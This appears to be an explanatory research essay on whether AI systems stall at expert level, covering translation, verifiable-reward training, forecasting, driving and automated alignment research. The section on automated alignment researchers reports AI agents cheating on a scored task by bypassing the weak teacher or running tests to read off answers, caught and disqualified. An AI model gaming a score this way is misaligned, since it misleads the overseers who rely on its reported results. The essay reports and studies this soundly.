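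The raters' scores are better evidence of a human advantage on these items, because the raters had not written the rules. They scored the human version only 4.4 points above Gemini's before seeing the rules, and 22.7 points above it with the rules in view. The raters may have missed Gemini's mistakes at first, or thought them minor. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the score of the same human translation rose by 9.4 points. The rules probably also helped the raters see what the human translator had got right.

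Without the rules, all six AI judges tested scored Gemini's translations above the human ones, and one, GPT-5.4 Mini, even scored Google Translate slightly above the human version. Most also favoured their own translations. With the rules, their rankings of the systems were much closer to the human raters', and their bias towards their own translations mostly shrank.

Judging a translation can take as much skill as making it. A model that fails to identify the nurses as men will use the wrong Czech word when it translates and fail to flag that word when it judges. The same difficulty may arise when AI systems judge research. A rule helps because checking for a mistake its author has already found is easier than discovering it.

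The models that Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues tested also translated better when they could read the rules first, passing 89.8% of the items on average, compared with 7.3% without help. Part of this improvement is trivial because many rules give away the answer, for instance by stating that "babka" in a certain sentence means the pastry. But it does show that the models could usually write an acceptable translation once they knew what to look out for. They seldom identified the difficulty themselves, and passed only 13.0% when they had to write their own rules before translating.

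## What lifted systems past experts where a stall ended?

Backgammon and Go programs matched or passed the best players after they began to learn from the results of their own games. This suggests that stalls end when systems learn from outcomes instead of expert judgement. Machine translation does not fit this hypothesis well, because the best systems overtook many of the professional translations even though a translation has no outcome to check it against. Mathematics and programming, hurricane forecasting, forecasting of world events, and driving allow a better test, because something other than an expert's opinion can show whether the system was right.

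### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually starts from a language model that has already learned from human text. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
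2. A program checks each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. An attempt that passes gets a reward r of 1, and one that fails gets 0.
3. Each attempt's reward is compared with those of the whole group: Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).
4. Training makes the words in attempts with a positive Â more likely and those in attempts with a negative Â less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

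If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65, so rarer successes have a stronger effect.

Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it can find a method that no person has written down. But people often still supply the problem, along with its answer or tests. Yang and colleagues describe five levels, starting with L0, where people judge every attempt. At L1, reusable evaluators based on human criteria do the judging. At L2, the rewards need no human evaluation, and at L3 the system also generates its own tasks. L4 is an idealized loop in which the model, its tasks and its rewards all develop together. As human checking decreases, the risk grows that the model will learn to exploit the reward instead of doing the task.

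If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight. AlphaStar had similar trouble discovering strategies without human replays. Language models largely avoid this trouble because human text has already taught them to make reasonable attempts.

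Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, concludes from this that outcome feedback gets too much of the credit for progress in programming. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about a whole program and does not show where the mistake is. Training on existing programs corrects the model at every token. Zhao ranks tasks by the quality of their feedback and argues that this predicts progress better than the size of the model does:

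| Level | Feedback | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because rival explanations fit all possible data | The halting problem (whether any given program will ever stop) |
| 1 | Adversarial, because the target shifts as the system learns | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Spam detection |
| 3 | Indirect, because errors come to light but success is never confirmed | Testing a program |
| 4 | Direct, because every output can be verified at once | Checking a formal proof |

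### Mathematics and programming

Models trained on human text got steadily better at mathematics without reaching the level of strong competitors. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of school competition problems. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 of 20 problems from the set, while the best model scored 6.9%. Google's Minerva, which had extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, reached 50.3% in 2022 by taking the most common answer from many attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60.3% in 2024. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and it scored 94.8% in September 2024.

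The jump from GPT-4o to o1 fits the hypothesis, but o1 also used far more computing power for each answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a cleaner test in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero from an existing base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions at that stage. On a 2024 American competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its size and earlier training text were unchanged, so the gain came from the reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from the model learning to write longer reasoning.

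Systems then passed most human competitors. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. On FrontierMath, where o4-mini had narrowly beaten the average MIT team, models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026).

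AI systems have made similar gains on longer programming tasks. METR, an evaluation organisation, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

By autumn 2026, AI systems were also solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. An AI-assisted proof of the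 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November.

Nobody could have copied these proofs from human text, so they are the clearest cases of AI going beyond its human examples. But they don't show how much training contributed, because a proof checker also helps after training by finding valid proofs among many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing a valid proof, 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one, and the checker identifies it. In a field without a checker, someone would have to search through the 10,000 attempts by hand.

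### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether RLVR teaches models anything new. They compared trained models with the base models they came from, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt:

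pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better when k was small, such as a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large. This held for several model families and training algorithms, and for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent but did not extend the range of problems a model could solve.

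Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but with 100 attempts at each problem it solves practically all of them. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, because it eliminates methods that rarely worked. Pass@1 rises to 63%, but pass@100 falls to 70%.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, added new reasoning patterns. Distillation is a form of imitation, so in these experiments imitation extended the models' abilities and outcome feedback did not, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

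One objection is that a base model can be right by luck. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued in June 2025 that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead at all values of k, although they relied on another language model to judge the reasoning. But luck is a poor explanation for the programming results, since a random program almost never passes its tests.

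Others suspected that the training runs had been too short or the problems badly chosen. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training that controls the difficulty of the problems. Practice on easier problems could help by making success on a hard one frequent enough for the model to learn from. If it raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a success rises from 0.8% to 34%.

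The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A program that types at random would eventually produce any proof, so "the base model could already do it" means little unless the number of attempts is realistic. If training raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, most users would call that a new ability. Outcome feedback can create skill from nothing, since AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. The findings of Yue and colleagues are good evidence that typical training runs on language models in early 2025 did much less than that, and that much of those models' ability came from human text.

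### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast against the storm's actual path within days. In June 2025, Google DeepMind introduced an AI model for tropical cyclones. It learned from labelled examples, as an image classifier does, and not by trial and error. The training data were reconstructions of past global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, so the labels recorded what storms did rather than what experts had predicted.

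*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the center did, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also beaten the official forecasts at most lead times in 2025. Its forecasts of wind strength were only about as accurate as the center's, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases was the most accurate.

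The official forecasters did worse than DeepMind's model alone, even though the center began using the model in its forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Part of the difference is deliberate. Evacuations depend on the official forecasts, so the center changes them gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy to avoid sudden reversals. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, DeepMind's predictions had much smaller errors than the official ones, but at first they changed far more from one forecast to the next.

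The sample is also smaller than it looks, because successive forecasts for one storm tend to share their errors. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, counts 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific for the whole season. The only Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, came in October, so Franklin's comparison included no Atlantic hurricanes. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and Isaias came ashore there. Conventional models had initially predicted landfall in Louisiana. This correct forecast and a second winning season make luck an unlikely explanation.

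Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the model provides up to an extra day of warning.

Outcome data does not guarantee such results. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than assuming the historical average. A correction introduced in August 2026 cut the error to about a third in the centre's tests on the previous year's storms. One likely cause of the error is that the reconstructed weather maps used as training labels are too coarse to show a hurricane's narrow ring of strongest winds. If so, the labels understated the strength of most hurricanes, and the model learned a systematic error as it would from a biased expert. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) also stresses how much AI hurricane models differ.

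DeepMind's model is evidence that outcome data can take a system past experts, but it is weaker evidence about how stalls end, because hurricane-track forecasts had been improving for decades before AI.

### Forecasts of world events

Elections and wars also have outcomes, but these may arrive months after a forecast, and each event happens only once. Researchers therefore average over many questions, often with the Brier score:

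B = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so the score can also serve as a reward in training.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. It matched or surpassed the accuracy of o1, then one of the best models. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a larger attempt from March 2026. Mantic, a forecasting company, trained an open model on about 10,000 questions whose answers became known only after the model's training text ended.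 On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models.

Research agents had gathered information on each question beforehand, and the model had tools for expressing its forecasts. Without the research and tools, it gained only 3 points from training and never reached 38.6, the score at which the better-equipped version started. Good information therefore mattered at least as much as outcome feedback. Until then, as far as Mantic knew, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had used language models not specially trained in forecasting. These systems came close to the best human forecasters without learning from the outcomes of forecasts, though training on other tasks may have helped.

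The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, each round has 250 questions from prediction platforms, such as whether a conflict will cause a certain number of military casualties, and 250 generated from data series such as share prices. The two sets count equally. The human standard comes from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

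In late 2025, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress for the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

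Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they do better in teams. Newer systems answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts for difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

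Another objection is that the systems may lean on human forecasts. ForecastBench normally shows forecasters a market probability for each platform question, recorded ten days before the deadline, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the figures it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by simply copying them. The results are on an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), with B adjusted for difficulty, so higher is better:

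| Forecaster, 11 August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 when given the price. Without it they scored 51.5, which is little better than answering 50% every time. Much of the score on these questions therefore reflects the pooled judgement of human bettors. The comparison with the superforecasters is still fair, because they had seen the prices too.

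Metaculus, a forecasting platform, recruits professionals each season, which keeps its human baseline current. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals, where a score of zero is a tie. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far too small to be significant, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

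These results suggest that AI systems match the best forecasters but don't clearly beat them. Alexander (2026) goes slightly further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind specialized ones. A lead would be hard to detect. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve, and some of the remaining uncertainty may be irreducible. If scores level off here, that will be weak evidence that the systems have stopped improving.

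Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. Alexander discusses conditional questions, such as how one party's election victory would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

### Driverless cars and rare situations

Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 its director, Chris Urmson, hoped that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, first opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in 2020, and only around Phoenix. The cars had handled ordinary traffic for years, but the remaining problem was unusual events, such as a pedestrian lying in the road after another car's collision. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study vehicle safety, call this the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article. Dangerous situations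 are so uncommon in normal driving that a system learns almost nothing about them from most recorded miles.

Crash data suggest that Waymo has largely overcome this where it operates. A 2025 comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 79% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who analysed nearly 100 million miles of Waymo's data for The New York Times in December 2025, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones.

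Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and their human crash rates depend on assumptions. Waymo has to report even minor collisions, whereas people often don't report theirs to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human rate upwards for injury crashes. They also weighted it towards the streets where Waymo drives most and left out motorways. Insurance claims are a partly independent check because they don't depend on police reports. In a study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers, although Waymo's figure rests on only two claims.

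Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At a human death rate of λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles.

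Waymo's research suggests that outcome feedback was partly responsible for the progress. In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale found that a system trained to imitate people drove poorly even with 30 million examples, partly because good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake. The researchers added artificial near-misses and penalized collisions. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Yiren Lu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding the system for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It failed 38% less often than imitation alone in the most difficult situations, though imitation alone did well in easy ones. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a simulated driver on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play without any human driving data, and it outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks.

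These experiments fit the hypothesis well, but they took place in simulators. On the road, several things changed at once, since Waymo's cars also have laser sensors, radar, detailed maps, and staff who can advise them remotely. Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that models trained to predict how traffic will move, a form of imitation, keep improving with more data and computing power. No published road test has changed only the source of feedback, so nobody can say how much of the fall in crashes is due to that change.

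Unusual situations still cause trouble for Waymo's cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and many of the cars stopped in the street. They could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they asked remote staff for confirmation so often that the requests piled up. The same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

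The crash rates also don't compare Waymo with experts, since the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. For a stricter comparison, Waymo's researchers simulated an ideal driver, always attentive and never impaired, in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. The ideal driver would have avoided 10 of the collisions and Waymo's system 12, a difference too small to show that the system is better.

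## Will the skills that alignment research needs stall in the same way?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to check that they do. Some of it resembles ordinary engineering, with experiments that produce a score within hours. Other parts consist of judging whether a research idea is promising or an argument is sound, and often the only feedback is other researchers' opinions. In recent tests of scored work, AI has matched or beaten the experts who took part. It was still behind on judgement in 2026, but the tests of judgement are small and the experts often disagree, so it is too early to call this a stall.

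### Sorting the skills by their feedback

| Skill | Feedback | Closest earlier case | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments to improve a measured result | A score, within hours | Go and programming | The rules of Go define winning, but researchers have to choose the score, and a system may raise it by cheating |
| Finding demonstrable flaws | A demonstration that others can repeat | Computer-checked proofs | A valid proof settles the matter, but a failed search for flaws does not show that there are none |
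| Choosing research directions | Results, after months or years | Forecasts of world events | Events happen whatever the forecaster says, but a direction that nobody pursues produces no result |
| Weighing conceptual arguments | Experts' ratings | Translation | Bilingual readers can often recognise a mistranslation once someone points it out, but philosophers may go on disagreeing |
| Interpreting what people value | People's own reports and approval | Labelling emotions in comments | Commenters usually know what they felt, but people may not know what they would want after careful thought |

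A single project can need several of these skills. For example, a test for deception in a model produces a score, but whether the score measures deception is a conceptual question. A false statement is deceptive only if the model in some sense believes otherwise, and researchers disagree about when a model believes something.

### Can a weak supervisor bring out a stronger model's skill?

People may eventually have to supervise systems that know more than they do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers to find the best score it could reach, the strong ceiling. The share of the performance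 gap recovered is then:

PGR = (student − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60, the strong ceiling is 80 and the student scores 72, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it reaches the strong ceiling despite the faulty labels.

On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, 10% would mean a score of 62. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, so this task is the closest to everyday supervision by human approval.

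A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from human text and needs the labels mainly to identify the task. But the supervisor's labeling errors are systematic, so with unlimited training the student should learn to copy them all, and the PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in the preference task. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data.

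"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reduced the problem by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap typically recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of the paper's methods worked in every setting.

The analogy with human supervisors may be too optimistic. GPT-4 was trained on plenty of text by people who could do these tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman work. Future models will also have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

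Later theory supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak teacher and to training the student to fit the teacher's labels too closely. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. Roughly, the assumptions are that the student can represent the right answers but not all of the teacher's mistakes, and someone who can't judge the answers can't check this directly.

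### Research with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how AI agents worked on this problem in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a four-billion-parameter model on labels from a much smaller one. Each agent had a different, deliberately vague starting point. The agents shared their findings in a forum and could send any method to a server that returned its PGR.

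Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

The agents had found their methods on a set of chat tasks. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47, still twice the human result). The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement, although this was a single trial with simple scoring.

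Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, ran them against tests and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

The server could calculate a PGR only because Anthropic had the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman system on tasks they could not judge would have no such score. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can do alignment research once someone has turned it into a scored problem, and Anthropic says the problem it chose was unusually well suited to this.

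In a follow-up in August, agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small models, including deception and power-seeking. For each failure, Anthropic used three groups of benchmarks: one for the agents to improve on, one held back to test whether the correction carried over, and one to check that general ability had not dropped. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls the results "early positive signals". But the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and Anthropic did not test whether the corrections would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

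*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with human experts more carefully. It divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and measures only the last two. Its eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The human or AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent runs every experiment, so programming skill should matter little. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

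The researchers recruited 24 experts, some from leading AI companies, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because there are few tasks and results vary greatly between them. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

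Every task comes with a quick, reliable score, which much real research lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks that did not reveal how they would score the result. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with had seen the score. But the newer model kept roughly the same proportional lead over the older one, which suggests that progress on scored work carries over at least partly to work without a score.

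Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human submissions contained none either, so people showed no advantage in originality on these tasks. People were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments could be harmful in safety research, where a chance result may make a system look safer than it is.

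### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good proposal for AI safety research from a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model gets a point when it prefers the same proposal as the researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would score 50%, and nearly all the models were too close to that to rule out luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, even though they were among the best models at general agent tasks.

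Before any discussion, the researchers' own preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the scores that the raters felt strongly about. This was agreement with researchers outside the pair, so the rise can't simply mean that one partner persuaded the other. Keeping only proposals at least two points apart raised agreement to 77%.

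The benchmark therefore covers only the clearest cases. For many pairs of proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a system to reach or exceed. A model would also lose a point for recognising a good idea that the researchers had undervalued. Someone would have to carry out both projects to find out whose judgement was better, and even then one project could succeed by luck.

METR has begun to test similar skills. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on programming and on tasks that are hard to score. In one of the hard-to-score tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of the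 designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design may be able to clear that bar without being useful. Either way, the models have improved, but a trend based on such judgments is much less precise than one based on scores.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports more favourable figures from Anthropic, which compared the next step a model proposed in real research sessions with the researcher's own. The model's step was judged better in half of the comparisons for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60% for Claude Mythos. These figures are second-hand, and a step that looks better may not lead to a better result. Choosing the next step in a project is also easier to learn from examples than choosing the project, because each project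 involves many steps.

### Arguments that no outcome settles

Some questions in alignment cannot yet be settled by experiment, such as whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour once a system has far more power. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for reasoning about such questions. The main one, LMCA, has 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Its makers assume that experts who disagree about the conclusion can still judge how good an argument is. A model rates the arguments, and Epoch AI reports how strongly its ratings correlate with experts' ratings.

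There are 2,140 expert ratings, so more than half of the arguments were rated by only one expert. This makes it hard to say what a perfect score would be. Suppose each expert's rating reflects an argument's real quality plus random personal error, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. The ratings of a judge who always knew the real quality would then correlate with a single expert's at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that reached 0.6 would look mediocre but agree with experts better than they agree with each other. If the experts share a bias, the same score could mean that the model had just learned the bias.

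Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's version of the task. Training may narrow the gap. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple additional training on examples made a model better at rating critiques. The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so the model was not relying on style alone. But most of the gain came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. Rejecting bad arguments is useful, but it may be much easier than choosing between two good ones.

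### Can people judge work they could not have produced?

If people can recognise better work than they can produce, a system trained on their approval could surpass them. One way to help people judge work is to give them rules for what to look for, which changed how raters judged translations. Researchers have also tried two more general kinds of help, critiques and debate.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also found that models' critiques may leave out flaws that the models can detect. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to find mistakes in computer programs. For naturally occurring mistakes in a chatbot's code, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to those written by paid humans 63% of the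 time. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made this mistake less often than the model alone and caught a similar number of real bugs.

Critiques of code work well partly because a reviewer can run the program to see whether a reported bug is real. Reviewers usually have no comparable way to check a claim that a research plan rests on a false assumption.

In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge decides. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories. The judges could not read the stories, but the debaters could show them verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one. In an earlier experiment by Julian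 Michael and colleagues, the debaters were people, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

These judges lacked information rather than skill, since they could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the judge had the whole question but was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still beat a single adviser, but the results were mixed when it was compared with letting the judge answer alone. Alignment research is probably closer to this second situation, because a reviewer can read a whole safety argument and still miss what is wrong with it.

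### Moral advice

Someone also has to decide what AI systems should do, and models already give moral advice that people like. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the column's writer, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found in 2024 that 299 adults also rated GPT-4's moral explanations above human ones, though students wrote the human ones.

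A high rating shows that readers found an answer convincing, and perhaps clear and kind, but not that the advice was right. The raters were members of the public, who may prefer an answer that agrees with them, and one columnist can't represent ethicists in general. As in translation, slower and more expert raters might reach a different verdict. But they would solve only part of the problem, because moral philosophers disagree about what would make advice correct, while professional translators can compare a translation with its source.

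Interpreting a particular person's wishes is an easier case, because that person can say whether the system understood them. Researchers could also ask people months later whether they still think the system's advice was good. That would provide a kind of outcome feedback, although the advice might have changed what those people value.

### Does skill transfer, or does the system learn to persuade?

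Whether the less checkable skills will stall depends largely on how much a system can apply to them from what it learns in other areas. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research but many ways to fail. He is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as proofs. A great deal of automated work of this kind could then help people automate the rest safely.

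Translation supports this hope, since translation systems overtook many professionals without any outcome to learn from. It is also encouraging that METR's ratings of AI-designed tests have improved, and that a weak-to-strong method agents developed on chat tasks then worked on mathematics.

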